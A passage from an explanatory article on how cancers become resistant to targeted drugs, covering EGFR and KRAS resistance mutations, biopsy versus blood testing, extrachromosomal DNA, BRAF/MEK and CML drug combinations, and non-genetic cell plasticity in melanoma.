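That frequency is roughly a hundred times what Bozic's model predicts for one particular mutation in a billion-cell tumor. Part of the difference is because these cells have 8 to 10 copies of the EGFR gene, and a mutation in any one of them is enough for resistance. A mutation unusually early in the cell line's history could explain more of the difference.

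To see whether T790M could also arise during treatment, Hata's team grew ten new populations from single cells, which removed any earlier mutants. None produced fast-growing colonies within two weeks. The team then took 14 pools from one population and kept treating them for up to 40 weeks. All 14 became resistant, eight with T790M and six without it. The team estimated a 0.6 percent chance that the late mutants had been present from the start. These mutations arose in cells that had first survived gefitinib without a resistance mutation.

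The older and newer mutants also responded differently to the next drug, WZ4002, which blocks EGFR even when it has T790M. It killed cells from a line that had become resistant early, but mainly stopped the growth of cells from a line that had become resistant late. In mice, tumors from the early line shrank much more than those from the late line. Both lines would test positive for the same resistance mutation, yet a drug that targets this mutation could eradicate only one of them.

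Blocking a known mutant from the start can still delay tumor regrowth. In mice with tumors from the same cell line, erlotinib worked until about day 32, when the tumors began to grow back with T790M. Rociletinib, which also blocks the mutant form, prevented T790M clones from emerging and kept the tumors stable for about 100 days, according to *Circulating tumour DNA profiling reveals heterogeneity of EGFR inhibitor resistance mechanisms*.

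Resistant cells also exist in untreated patients. Maheswaran and colleagues used very sensitive tests to find small T790M clones in some lung cancers before treatment, according to *miRNAs and resistance to EGFR—TKIs in EGFR-mutant non-small cell lung cancer*. *Resistance of Lung Cancer to EGFR-Specific Kinase Inhibitors* reports that Turke and colleagues found cells with extra copies of MET in patients who had not yet taken an EGFR inhibitor.

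### Several kinds of resistance at once

Tumors throughout the body shed DNA into the blood, so one blood sample can contain mutations from many metastases. In *Liquid versus tissue biopsy for detecting acquired resistance and tumor heterogeneity* (2019), Parikh, Leshchiner and colleagues tested the blood of 42 patients whose digestive system cancers had begun to grow again after a targeted drug had shrunk or stabilized them.

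The blood of 32 patients contained at least one genetic change known to cause resistance. Seventeen of these patients had more than one, with a median of three and a maximum of nine. None of these changes emerged in a comparison group whose cancers had grown after chemotherapy without a targeted drug, which suggests that the targeted drugs selected for them.

One of the patients, a 53-year-old man with a BRAF mutation in his colorectal cancer, took three targeted drugs together: cetuximab against EGFR, encorafenib against BRAF, and alpelisib against PI3K, a kinase in a parallel growth pathway. The combination controlled the cancer for 16 months. A biopsy of a growing liver tumor then showed a KRAS mutation. His blood also contained a mutation in NRAS, a close relative of KRAS, and DNA with extra copies of the EGFR gene. Doctors later found the extra EGFR copies in a brain metastasis and the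 NRAS mutation in a liver sample, but no single biopsy contained all three changes.

In another patient, some tumors appeared to lack the drug's target. This 58-year-old woman had stomach cancer with a gene fusion involving FGFR2, a growth receptor, and an FGFR inhibitor kept the disease stable for four months. After her death, Parikh's team examined 17 tumor samples. One resistance mutation was the main one in the liver, and a different one was in most other places. The stomach samples had little of either mutation and no clear sign of the gene fusion. The cancer cells there probably descended from cells that had branched off before the fusion occurred, so the drug would have had little effect on them.

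KRAS inhibitors have produced similar results. In KRYSTAL-1, a trial of the KRAS G12C inhibitor adagrasib, researchers found at least six other KRAS mutations in patients whose cancers had become resistant, according to *Therapeutic strategies for KRAS G12C-mutant non-small cell lung cancer*. One of these, Y96D, changes the pocket where the drug binds. Other resistant tumors have extra copies of genes for growth receptors such as EGFR, HER2 and MET. *KRAS G12C–Targeted Therapy in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* notes that mutations in KRAS itself often occur alongside other resistance changes in separate clones. But genetic changes may account for only about half of the resistance to these drugs, according to *KRAS inhibitors*.

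*Rapid idiosyncratic mechanisms of clinical resistance to KRAS G12C inhibition* (Tsai, Woodcock and colleagues, 2022) describes a 77-year-old man with lung cancer who took sotorasib. His measurable tumors had shrunk by about 35 percent after seven weeks, but a few lesions were growing by week 13, and he stopped the drug at week 17. The researchers compared four samples from before sotorasib with 13 from after his death and found no new mutations in KRAS or in the pathway it controls.

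The researchers found that six distant metastases shared an origin with a tumor in a lymph node under his chin, which doctors had sampled before he took the drug. This suggests that sotorasib had favored a branch of the cancer that already existed. Many of the later tumors also had a smaller proportion of DNA with the KRAS G12C mutation. Even two neighboring lymph nodes near the liver appeared to contain tumors from different clones. These findings come from one patient, and the researchers had no samples from the weeks when his tumors were shrinking, so they could not directly observe that branch becoming dominant.

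### What a single biopsy misses

When a cancer becomes resistant, doctors may choose the next drug based on a biopsy. Parikh and colleagues compared a blood test with a biopsy of one tumor in 23 of their patients. The biopsy found at least one resistance change in 11 patients, but multiple changes in only two. The blood test found changes that the biopsy had missed in 18 patients. The biopsy found a change that the blood test had missed in only one patient, and a more sensitive blood test then detected it.

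Suppose a patient has three resistant clones of equal size, each with a different mutation, but the biopsy detects only one. Adding a second drug that kills that clone would reduce the number of resistant cells by a third. If the other two clones grow by 1 percent a day, they will replace the lost cells in about 40 days.

Gastrointestinal stromal tumors, which form in the wall of the stomach or gut, usually respond to imatinib, a kinase inhibitor, but later acquire additional mutations. *Early and Next-Generation KIT/PDGFRA Kinase Inhibitors and the Future of Treatment* reports that in some studies, up to 70 percent of patients had different mutations in different metastases. Each drug used after imatinib works against only some of these mutations, so some tumors may shrink while others keep growing.

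Blood tests only partly solve this problem. Pereira and colleagues had blood samples from nine of their autopsy patients. The samples contained all 62 mutations shared by every metastasis, but only 47 of the 121 found in only some metastases. Parikh's blood tests probably did better because they looked for resistance changes, which the drugs had already caused to spread. A clone too small for these tests to detect could still cause the next relapse. In about a quarter of Parikh's patients, neither the blood nor the biopsy revealed any known cause of resistance.

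### Gains and losses of chromosomes

A point mutation changes one letter of DNA, but when a chromosome fails to separate properly during cell division, one daughter cell gains a copy and the other loses one, which changes the dose of hundreds or thousands of genes at once. Cancers whose chromosomes often change in number or structure have chromosomal instability.

These changes can help a cell resist a drug. Extra copies of a gene may produce more of a protein than the drug can block, or strengthen a pathway that bypasses the drug's target. Losing a chromosome segment can remove the last working copy of a gene that restrains growth. Hessey and colleagues found 63 cases in which a cancer had disabled both copies of such a gene. In 13 of these, the cancer disabled the first copy in the original tumor and the second in a metastasis.

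Some cancer cells also double all their chromosomes. This had happened in 22 of Hessey's 24 patients, often more than once, and about a quarter of the doublings occurred in metastases. Spare copies of every gene can protect a cell from mutations that would otherwise harm it. Clones that founded metastases had more chromosome changes than those that did not, especially clones that spread beyond the chest. This is an association with the ability to spread, not with drug resistance.

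Chromosomal instability doesn't always make metastases very different from one another. Although 26 of 30 samples from four kidney tumors in Gerlinger's study had distinct patterns of chromosome gain and loss, Pereira and colleagues found that metastases from the same patient usually had similar patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical, the typical similarity ranged from 0.77 to 0.99 across patients, compared with as low as 0.42 for point mutations. In patients whose metastases had similar patterns, the main chromosome changes had probably occurred before the cancer spread.

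### Genes on circles of DNA

Some cancer cells carry genes on extrachromosomal DNA (ecDNA), large circles of DNA separate from the chromosomes. Researchers first saw these circles in the 1960s but long considered them unimportant, according to *Extrachromosomal DNA as a Driver of Therapeutic Escape in Cancer*. *Research Advances of Extrachromosomal Circular DNA in Breast Cancer* reports that they occur in about 17 percent of cancers and often carry genes that drive growth. A cell can contain hundreds of copies, according to *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression*.

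A chromosome has a centromere, the attachment point that lets a dividing cell send one copy to each daughter. The circles have none, so the daughters inherit them largely at random. Suppose a cell has 10 circles and copies each one before dividing. The 20 circles then divide between the two daughters like 20 coin tosses. Each daughter receives 10 on average, with a standard deviation of

√(20 × ½ × ½) ≈ 2.2

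The daughters receive exactly 10 copies each in only about 18 percent of divisions. In the other 82 percent, they receive different doses of the gene. By comparison, a mutation at one particular DNA letter occurs about once in a billion divisions.

Differences in the number of circles also accumulate as cells divide. If the number doesn't affect survival, the average stays at 10, but after ten divisions the standard deviation is about 7. By then about 5 percent of cells have no circles, and roughly a tenth have 20 or more. If a drug favors cells with a high or low dose of the gene, such cells are already present.

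This could help explain why some cancers become resistant to targeted drugs within weeks or months, and why the resistance sometimes fades. If a drug favors cells with many circles, those cells soon become common. Uneven inheritance keeps producing cells with fewer circles, which can spread again after treatment stops if they grow faster without the drug.

Having many circles of extrachromosomal DNA that carry the EGFR gene can also put a cancer cell at a disadvantage when the patient takes an EGFR inhibitor. Cells that have moved the circles' DNA into their chromosomes may then come to dominate the tumor, according to *The newfound relationship between extrachromosomal DNAs and excised signal circles*.

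About 30 percent of tumors with circles have two or more kinds, carrying different growth genes or the DNA switches that control them, according to *The maintenance and de-mixing of extrachromosomal DNA variants in single cells*. A single division could therefore change a cell's dose of two growth genes. The review *Extrachromosomal DNA* describes recently identified sequences that tether circles to chromosomes during division and help the daughter cells keep them, so inheritance isn't completely random. The coin-toss calculation shows how quickly differences can arise, but it may overstate how many cells lose their circles.

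Bozic's model counts only single-letter mutations, so it may greatly underestimate the number of resistant cells in cancers where chromosome changes or DNA circles can cause resistance.

### HIV is diverse too

Diversity alone can't explain why combinations fail. HIV is also highly diverse within a patient, yet three drugs usually keep it suppressed.

A combination's success depends on whether any one cell or virus can withstand all of the drugs at once. Suppose a tumor contains nine clones that resist drug A in nine different ways, but drug B kills all nine. Giving both drugs could still eliminate the tumor. A second tumor with only one resistant clone is less diverse, but it will be harder to treat if that clone resists both drugs, because the combination will fail.

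HIV's diversity is mostly of the first kind, since a mutant that resists one class of drug usually remains vulnerable to the others. Cancer cells have more ways to escape. Some of the stomach cancer samples appeared to lack the target of the woman's drug, whereas HIV can't reproduce without reverse transcriptase. In the man with colorectal cancer, clones with three different genetic changes grew despite a three-drug combination.

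Greater diversity still raises the risk, because a tumor with more kinds of resistant cell is more likely to contain one that resists the whole combination. The melanoma study *Pre-existing cell states predict resistance to multiple treatments* looked for such cells by tagging 350,000 cells with barcodes, letting them double about six times and dividing them among six treatments, including dabrafenib and trametinib. Some clones became resistant to only one treatment, while others could resist several. A combination can kill a clone that resists only one of its drugs if the other drugs work, but a clone that resists every drug will survive even if the tumor contains few other variants.

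## Single changes that defeat several drugs

The multiplication rule holds only if a cell needs one change to resist the first drug and a separate change to resist the second. In many cancers, a single change is enough to resist both. This is most likely when the two drugs act on the same chain of proteins, as BRAF and MEK inhibitors do, or bind to the same part of one protein, as several leukemia drugs do. In Bozic's model, if even one such mutation was possible, patients who would probably have been cured would probably relapse.

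### Two blocks on one signal

BRAF and MEK inhibitors block neighboring steps in the signal that passes from RAS to BRAF to MEK to ERK. RAS activates BRAF and two related proteins, ARAF and CRAF, which join in pairs and then activate MEK. The mutated BRAF in melanoma can signal unpaired, without RAS, and BRAF inhibitors work well against it in that form. But if RAS becomes more active, the mutated BRAF also forms pairs. A BRAF inhibitor may then block one member of a pair while the other keeps signaling, according to *Current State of Melanoma Therapy and Next Steps*.

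The MEK inhibitor should block the signal that gets past the BRAF inhibitor, but a strong enough signal can get past both. Suppose each drug lets a tenth of the signal through, and a cell needs a fifth of its normal signal to divide. With one drug, the cell gets a tenth, so doubling the signal would be enough. With both, it gets a hundredth and would need a 20-fold increase. That is harder to achieve, but the cell only needs more of the same change, not a second, unrelated one. Real signaling isn't this proportional, but a cell with enough extra BRAF can overcome both drugs in roughly this way.

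Some MEK mutations also defeat both drugs, because they can make the MEK inhibitor less effective as well as bypass the block on BRAF. Drugs that block ERK, the next protein in the pathway, mostly still work against cells with these mutations, according to *Clinical Implications of Acquired BRAF Inhibitors Resistance in Melanoma*.

Treatment can strengthen the upstream signal through the kind of feedback Engelman described. *RAF and MEK Inhibitors in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* explains that active ERK normally restrains the growth receptors and RAS, and that this restraint weakens when the drugs suppress ERK.

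### What grows back in melanoma

In most of the melanomas that researchers have examined after both drugs stopped working, this pathway was active again, which suggests that the tumors still depended on it.

In *MAP kinase pathway alterations in BRAF-mutant melanoma patients with acquired resistance* (2014), Wagle, Van Allen and colleagues compared tumor samples taken from five patients before treatment with dabrafenib and trametinib and after resistance developed. Three of the five had new changes in the MAP kinase pathway. One was a mutation in MEK2, a close relative of MEK1. In the laboratory, this mutation made cells resistant to both drugs, but an ERK inhibitor still worked against them.

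Ten other patients on the same two drugs had 11 growing tumors. Nine of these tumors had a change that could reactivate the pathway and did not appear in samples from before treatment. Four had extra copies of BRAF, three had mutations in MEK1 or MEK2, and three had NRAS mutations, with one tumor having two of these kinds of change. Half of the patients relapsed within about four months, so they may not represent people who respond for longer.

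*Tunable-Combinatorial Mechanisms of Acquired Resistance Limit the Efficacy of BRAF/MEK Cotargeting* (Moriceau, Hugo and colleagues, 2015) describes the largest of these early series, with 28 resistant tumors from 15 patients. Ten patients had taken a BRAF and a MEK inhibitor from the start, and five had added the MEK inhibitor after vemurafenib alone stopped working. Nineteen of the 28 tumors had changes already known to cause resistance to BRAF inhibitors alone. Eight tumors had extra copies of BRAF, four had NRAS mutations and one had a KRAS mutation. Eight had lost CDKN2A, a gene that restrains cell division.

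Many of these changes were more extreme than those seen after a single drug. Some tumors had 74 or 88 copies of the mutated BRAF gene, and others combined two or three changes that each gave some resistance.

The MEK inhibitor does prevent some forms of resistance. Between 16 and 32 percent of melanomas that become resistant to a BRAF inhibitor make a shortened form of BRAF that the drug blocks poorly. MEK inhibitors usually still work against these cells, and none of the 11 tumors from the ten-patient series made the shortened protein. But Moriceau's team found that shortened BRAF can still lead to resistance to both drugs. When they added a MEK inhibitor to laboratory cells that already relied on shortened BRAF, the cells that became resistant made much more of it.

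Other resistant lines gave similar results. Cells with extra BRAF copies gained more copies, and cells with an NRAS mutation made more of the mutated protein. All of these lines became resistant to the two drugs much faster than cells that had never encountered either, because resistance to the first drug had already given them most of what they needed to resist the second.

Untreated cells could also become resistant to both drugs together. Moriceau and colleagues started with one untreated melanoma line and obtained one resistant clone with more than 160 copies of BRAF and another with about 20 copies plus a MEK1 mutation. About 4 percent of the MEK1 gene copies in the untreated line already had that mutation. When the researchers put several MEK1 mutations into cells with normal BRAF, the cells stayed about as sensitive to a MEK inhibitor. The mutation seems to have its full effect only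 with the extra BRAF.

Newer autopsy studies have found the same kinds of change throughout the body. *Multi-organ landscape of therapy-resistant melanoma* (Liu, Dharanipragada and colleagues, 2023) reported extra copies of BRAF in all six patients with sequenced tumors who had taken drugs against this pathway. In several patients, the copied stretch of DNA began and ended in different places in different tumors, which suggests the copying happened more than once. But two of the four patients who had received only checkpoint inhibitors also had extra BRAF copies, so targeted drugs can't account for all the extra copies.

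*Late-Stage Metastatic Melanoma Emerges through a Diversity of Evolutionary Pathways* (Spain, Coulton and colleagues, 2023) studied 14 patients, eight of whom had taken drugs against the pathway. It found NRAS mutations in two patients, one of whom had two different NRAS mutations in separate clones, and a MEK1 mutation in a third. Another patient, whose melanoma depended on a growth receptor called KIT, took two KIT inhibitors, one after the other, and neither worked well. Single cells from one metastasis had 43 to 134 copies of the KIT gene, apparently on circles of DNA. That many copies may have been enough to overcome both drugs.

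### A MEK inhibitor as a third drug

The BEACON trial in colorectal cancer allows a fairer comparison, because researchers randomly assigned patients to encorafenib and cetuximab with or without the MEK inhibitor binimetinib. Kopetz, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Molecular profiling of BRAF-V600E-mutant metastatic colorectal cancer*, compared tumor DNA in patients' blood before treatment and at the end of it. The table shows the share of patients who acquired each of the most common changes.

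| Change acquired during treatment | Encorafenib + cetuximab | Encorafenib + cetuximab + binimetinib |
|---|---|---|
| KRAS mutation | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| NRAS mutation | 37.3% | 25.5% |
| MEK1 mutation | 16.1% | 3.7% |
| Extra copies of MET | 17.0% | 19.6% |
| At least one of these | 61.8% | 58.3% |

Binimetinib sharply reduced MEK1 mutations, but the share of patients with at least one genetic change stayed almost the same. RAS mutations explain much of this. They help tumors resist cetuximab and also strengthen the signal that reaches BRAF and MEK, making that signal harder for the other two drugs to suppress.

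About 41 percent of patients on two drugs and 35 percent of those on three had acquired at least two of the changes. Most of the changes were present in only a small fraction of the tumor DNA, so a patient's changes may have been in different clones. But a blood test can't show which cells carried which change.

### Blocking EGFR and MEK from the start

Laboratory work on a related pair of drugs gave much more encouraging results. Misale, Bozic and colleagues (2015), in *Vertical suppression of the EGFR pathway prevents onset of resistance*, studied colorectal cancers that respond to antibodies against EGFR. They first introduced 27 altered genes, one at a time, into cells from two cancer lines. Each gene switched on a particular growth pathway. Only genes that activated the signal from RAS to ERK made the cells resistant to an EGFR antibody. If the routes to resistance converge on that signal,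 a MEK inhibitor should block most of them.

The researchers then treated millions of cells with cetuximab, the MEK inhibitor pimasertib, or both. In the two main cell lines, pimasertib alone did little. With cetuximab alone, resistant cells took over within 80 to 120 days. With both drugs from the start, no resistant cells had appeared after six months.

To estimate how many cells had been resistant at the beginning, they fitted this equation to the cell counts from a line called DiFi:

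number of cells after t days = a × e^(bt) + c × e^(dt)

Here a is the starting number of sensitive cells and c is the starting number of resistant cells. The rate b is negative because sensitive cells die off, and d is positive. The total number of cells falls at first and later rises, and we can infer from the shape of the curve how many cells were resistant at the start.

| Cells treated | Treatment | Estimated resistant cells at the start | Margin of error |
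|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million untreated cells | cetuximab | 1,077 | 240 to 1,915 |
| 10 million cells already resistant to cetuximab | cetuximab + pimasertib | 15,000 | 550 to 30,000 |

About one untreated cell in 10,000 resisted cetuximab, and about one in 700 of the cetuximab-resistant cells also resisted the two-drug combination. If untreated cells followed the same proportions, 10 million of them would contain one or two that resisted both drugs. One or two cells could easily die by chance, which would fit the fact that none grew. But a patient with 10¹¹ cancer cells would have about 16,000 such cells. Misale and colleagues think the true number before treatment is lower, because doubly resistant cells appeared only in populations that had already become resistant to cetuximab.

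Mouse experiments support the lower estimate. Researchers implanted pieces of one patient's tumor in mice and treated them for several weeks. Cetuximab alone shrank the tumors by about 70 percent, but they soon grew back when treatment stopped and kept growing after treatment resumed. Tumors treated with both drugs stayed undetectable or nearly so until the experiment ended at week 28. In another patient's tumor, resistance to cetuximab appeared at week 16, while the combination still worked at week 23. The tumors treated with both drugs in the first experiment had contained a total of about 1.6 billion cells across four mice, and none had produced a resistant population.

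Blocking one pathway twice can therefore work very well. The multiplication rule would predict almost no benefit from adding pimasertib, because nearly all the cells could withstand it alone. But adding it to cetuximab helped because cells respond to a MEK inhibitor such as pimasertib by activating EGFR, and cetuximab blocks that response. The combination also killed cells faster.

The advantage can also disappear quickly. When the researchers waited for cetuximab resistance before adding pimasertib, two of the cell lines responded, but others soon resumed growing. The *BAYONET trial* may face the same problem because it adds binimetinib after colorectal cancer has progressed on encorafenib and cetuximab. If the BEACON results are a guide, most of those patients will already have changes that a MEK inhibitor doesn't prevent.

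The laboratory evidence is also limited. The mouse tumors came from two patients, neither with a RAS or BRAF mutation, and the researchers ran the long experiment once for each cell line. Melanoma trials have already tested a pair of drugs against one pathway in hundreds of patients, and most of those patients relapsed.

### Three leukemia drugs and one mutation

Chronic myeloid leukemia is the simplest example of this problem. It depends on BCR-ABL, an abnormal kinase that arises when two genes fuse. Imatinib, dasatinib and nilotinib all block BCR-ABL at the pocket where it binds ATP. More than 50 known mutations cause resistance to one of these drugs, usually imatinib, but not to the others. The T315I mutation, in the middle of the pocket, causes resistance to all three.

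*Combination of Two but Not Three Current Targeted Drugs Can Improve Therapy* (Komarova, Katouli and Wodarz, 2009) models treatment that combines the three drugs. As in Bozic's later model, cells divide, die and mutate at random until treatment begins. In the main version, for each drug, 100 possible mutations cause resistance to that drug alone, and one other mutation causes resistance to all of them. Each mutation occurs once per billion divisions.

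A rough calculation with these figures shows why the second drug helps and the third doesn't.

| Drugs | Chance of T315I | Chance of a separate mutation against every drug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Two | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.00001 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Three | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻⁹ |

The second drug removes 99 percent of the risk, because most mutations that make a cell resistant to the first drug don't protect it from the second. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from T315I, and a third drug of the same kind can't reduce it. The table covers a single cell division, so it understates the risk from separate mutations, which real cells can collect one at a time. The conclusion is the same in the full model, which allows for this.

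In the model, a third drug began to help only when at least 1,000 different mutations could cause resistance to each drug alone, and it helped substantially at 10,000. Komarova and colleagues consider such numbers unrealistic. If only ten mutations could cause resistance to each drug and T315I arose ten times as often, even the second drug added little.

Komarova's team found that the best plan would be to combine a drug that works against T315I with two of the three existing drugs. This held even if the new drug shared one resistance mutation with the first existing drug and a different one with the second. In that case, each pair of drugs has a mutation that defeats both, but no single mutation defeats all three.

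Some drugs now work against T315I. Ponatinib binds in the ATP pocket like the older drugs but remains effective, according to *Genetic Landscape of Chronic Myeloid Leukemia and a Novel Targeted Drug*. Asciminib binds to a separate pocket and bends BCR-ABL into an inactive shape. T315I generally doesn't prevent this, but the recommended dose for patients with the mutation is 400 mg a day instead of 80 mg, according to *Therapeutic positioning of asciminib in chronic myeloid leukemia patients*.

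Asciminib has its own resistance mutations, and many of them leave the older drugs effective. In *Treatment-Emergent Resistance to Asciminib in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia Patients*, dasatinib overcame resistance caused by A337V, a mutation in asciminib's pocket. Asciminib is also active against ATP-pocket mutations, except those at position F359, according to *Therapeutic options for chronic myeloid leukemia*.

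### Parallel signals and drug pumps

A cell can also resist two drugs by relying on a growth signal that neither one blocks. In melanoma, the main alternative signal runs through the kinases PI3K and AKT. PTEN, a protein that restrains this pathway, is missing or damaged in some resistant tumors. In *Acquired resistance and clonal evolution in melanoma* (2014), among melanomas that had become resistant to a BRAF inhibitor alone, 22 percent had changes that strengthened the PI3K pathway, 70 percent had reactivated the signal to ERK, and some had both.

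The parallel pathway may do more to keep melanoma cells alive than to make them grow. In laboratory experiments, strong PI3K or AKT mutations did not let cells multiply in the presence of BRAF and MEK inhibitors, but they helped some dormant cells survive. When these cells later began to grow, they had reactivated the signal to ERK and no longer needed the original mutation. Drugs against PI3K might therefore help most if patients took them before the dormant cells began to grow. *Molecular Basis of BRAF Inhibitor Resistance in Melanoma* describes an experiment in which adding a drug against PI3K and mTOR to dabrafenib and trametinib controlled the growth of tumors with the MEK2 mutation that Wagle's team had found.

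In colorectal cancer, the receptor MET can also help tumors resist the drugs by activating both RAS and PI3K without EGFR. Patients in BEACON who acquired extra copies of MET died at more than twice the rate of those who didn't. This doesn't prove that MET shortened their lives, since more aggressive cancers may also be more likely to acquire extra copies.

Drug pumps can cause resistance even to drugs with unrelated targets. P-glycoprotein, a protein in the cell membrane, pushes many chemicals out of the cell, including several chemotherapy drugs and kinase inhibitors. A cell that makes more of it may keep two drugs below their effective concentrations at once. Choosing drugs with different binding sites doesn't help if the pump removes both. Antibodies such as cetuximab avoid the problem because they attach to the outside of the cell.

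Cells can make more of a drug pump without a mutation, so DNA sequencing may miss the increase. Pumps could explain the resistance in some of the nine tumors where Moriceau's team found no known resistance change, but so could many other mechanisms.

### Looking for pairs that don't share resistance

A good partner for a drug should kill the cells that resist it. In chronic myeloid leukemia, asciminib and a drug that binds the ATP pocket nearly meet this standard, and both can attach to BCR-ABL at the same time. Oruganti, Lindahl and colleagues studied asciminib with nilotinib for this reason in *Allosteric enhancement of the BCR-Abl1 kinase inhibition activity of nilotinib* (2022). An early trial has tested asciminib with nilotinib or dasatinib in patients. The 2026 review *Four Decades of Molecular Innovation in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia* calls the case for such pairs compelling, partly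 because they may keep cells from acquiring several mutations in the same BCR-ABL protein.

Researchers can also look for a partner drug that works against a known resistant mutant. Komarova and colleagues cite laboratory work on SGX393, an experimental drug that blocks BCR-ABL carrying the T315I mutation. Combined with nilotinib or dasatinib, it prevented resistance from emerging in cultured cells. This approach suits a cancer that depends on one protein with a well-known set of mutations. It is harder to apply to melanoma, where extra copies of BRAF, RAS mutations and MEK mutations can each make the same pair of drugs less effective.

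Resistance can also create a new weakness. Moriceau's melanoma cells resistant to both BRAF and MEK inhibitors grew less well when the researchers withdrew the drugs, apparently because the pathway then became too active. Cells resistant only to a BRAF inhibitor did not depend on the drug as strongly. Pausing treatment might therefore harm some doubly resistant cells, but any remaining sensitive cells could grow again. An ERK inhibitor alone did little against the doubly resistant cells, and at low doses it protected them when the other drugs were absent. Adding it to the BRAF and MEK inhibitors made the cells sensitive again.

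Proving that two drugs share no resistance mechanism requires testing a very large number of cells. Misale's team concluded from the 1.6 billion tumor cells in their mice that fewer than one in a billion could survive both drugs and start a resistant population. A patient with 10¹¹ cancer cells could still have up to 100 such cells, and one might be enough for a relapse.

Tests that add mutations one at a time can also miss resistance that has another cause. In the mice, about 2 percent of the tumor cells resisted cetuximab before treatment, even though resistance slowed their growth by about 5 percentage points a day. The formula used for HIV sets a mutant's frequency equal to its mutation rate divided by its growth disadvantage, which implies that new resistant cells arose at a rate of about 0.001 a day (0.02 × 0.05). A hundred possible point mutations would produce them at about one ten-thousandth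 of that rate, so most of the resistant cells must have arisen through larger genetic changes or without any genetic change.

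## Cells that change behavior without new mutations

Cancer cells can survive a drug without a new mutation. A skin cell and a nerve cell carry the same DNA but behave differently because they use different genes. Cancer cells can also change which genes they use, an ability biologists call plasticity. A blocked growth signal can recover within hours. Over days or weeks, a cell can enter a drug-tolerant state, and over months, a whole tumor can turn into a different type of cancer.

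The multiplication rule assumes that resistance is rare and that a cell either inherits it or lacks it. Plasticity can violate both assumptions, because many cells may be able to change state and can often change back.

### Signals that rebound within a day

In colorectal cancer with a BRAF mutation, the growth signal can recover quickly after a drug suppresses it. Only about 5 percent of these cancers respond to a BRAF inhibitor alone, far fewer than melanomas with the same mutation (Corcoran, 2012, *Resistance to RAF Inhibition in BRAF Mutant Colorectal Cancer*). The drugs completely suppressed the signal that runs through BRAF and MEK to ERK in the melanomas, but suppressed it only briefly in the colorectal cancers. *Targeting BRAF and RAS in Colorectal Cancer* reports that ERK activity in colorectal cell lines had risen again after 24 hours.

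In colorectal cancer, as in melanoma, lower ERK activity reduces the inhibition of RAS, and RAS then makes BRAF form pairs that the drug blocks poorly. EGFR is the main activator of RAS in colorectal cancer and is more active there than in melanoma, according to the review *Recent and Future Strategies to Overcome Resistance to Targeted Therapies and Immunotherapies*.

*Unresponsiveness of colon cancer to BRAF(V600E) inhibition through feedback activation of EGFR* (2012) reports a systematic search for kinases whose loss made vemurafenib work better. Researchers silenced the genes for many different kinases in human cells, and EGFR stood out.

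Counting resistant cells doesn't help here because nearly every cell in the tumor can respond this way. But the rebound follows a predictable route, so a second drug can block it, as cetuximab did in the BEACON trial. The cancer can still restore the same signal later. Ahronian and Corcoran (2015) report in *Effective MAPK Inhibition is critical for therapeutic responses in colorectal cancer* that the first known causes of acquired resistance to such combinations all reactivated the MAPK pathway.

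Even cells with the same DNA differ in how quickly the signal recovers. The 2021 melanoma study *Rapid signaling reactivation after targeted BRAF inhibition* found that fast recovery predicts which cells will keep dividing.

### Rare cells that happen to be ready

Luria and Delbrück found jackpots, or unusually large numbers of resistant bacteria, in a few of their cultures, which showed that the bacteria had mutated before they were exposed to the virus. Shaffer, Dunagin and colleagues ran the same kind of test on melanoma cells and found no jackpots (*Rare cell variability and drug-induced reprogramming*, 2017).

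Researchers started with a single cell, to remove most genetic differences, and grew separate cultures of about a million cells from its descendants. They added vemurafenib and counted the colonies that kept growing. In two experiments, with 43 and 29 cultures, the counts varied too little between cultures for cells to have reliably passed resistance to their daughters. Simulations of a stable inherited trait produced counts this even in no more than about one run in 800. Cells from a second patient gave a similar but weaker result. The researchers also sequenced 119 cancer genes in two resistant populations and found no new mutations.

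To see what set the survivors apart, Shaffer and colleagues measured the activity of individual genes in 8,672 untreated cells. Between one cell in 50 and one in 500 expressed each resistance gene they examined at a high level. These bursts of activity tended to occur together in the same cells. Thirteen cells expressed six of the genes at once, and two expressed eight.

One of the genes was EGFR, whose protein sits on the cell surface, so the researchers could sort living cells by how much of it they had. Cells with the most EGFR produced about eight times as many resistant colonies as a mixed sample. In another experiment, the advantage was about 13-fold when treatment began immediately, but it almost disappeared when the sorted cells first grew for a week without the drug. The cells had entered a resistant state and then left it. Time-lapse films showed that resistant colonies could come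 from cells that had been dividing normally, so these cells were not dormant.

The drug then made this temporary state permanent. In stably resistant cells, 1,456 genes were more active than in untreated cells. Only 72 of these genes were near their final level in cells that were ready to resist, but 600 were after a week of vemurafenib and 966 after four weeks. By then, stopping the drug no longer made the cells sensitive to it.

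### Different fates for nearly identical cells

In 2023 Goyal, Busch and colleagues asked whether the cells that survive this way all end up alike (*Diverse clonal fates emerge upon drug treatment of homogeneous cancer cells*). They again grew melanoma cells from a single ancestor, gave each cell a DNA barcode, and treated the cells with vemurafenib. At most one cell in 1,000 survived and formed a resistant colony.

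Some surviving cells expressed genes typical of smooth muscle, some expressed genes typical of the embryonic cells that give rise to pigment cells, and some resembled ordinary pigment cells. Some types formed large colonies while others barely divided, and the types also differed in how readily they invaded a gel. Whole-genome sequencing found no driver mutations that recurred among the resistant clones. Isolated colonies kept their type for one to two months in the drug.

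Goyal and colleagues used a twin experiment to test whether a cell's surroundings decided its fate. They let barcoded cells divide a few times, split them into two groups so that most clones had members in both, and treated the groups separately. Members of the same clone tended to survive in both groups and become the same type, even though they had different neighbors. Their fate depended mainly on the state they were in when treatment began.

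This suggests that cells pass on their state for a few divisions. Shaffer's cultures had gone through about 20 doublings, enough for the inherited state to be lost.

The drug dose also affected which clones survived and what they became. At a tenth of the usual dose of vemurafenib, about 2.5 times as many colonies became resistant, and many came from clones that the usual dose would have killed. Of the 46 clones that survived both doses and became one slow-growing type at the usual dose, 38 became a type resembling pigment cells at the lower dose.

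The MEK inhibitor trametinib killed most of the pigment-like cells that survived vemurafenib, so a second drug can remove some kinds of surviving cells. But cells that resisted the combination looked just like cells that resisted trametinib alone.

Tumors in patients show similar variety. Goyal and colleagues examined 93 small regions of tumors from four people whose melanomas had relapsed after targeted therapy. Neighboring regions of the same tumor often expressed genes typical of different resistant types. However, patients' cells aren't genetically uniform, so mutations may account for some of the differences.

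### Why more drugs may not help

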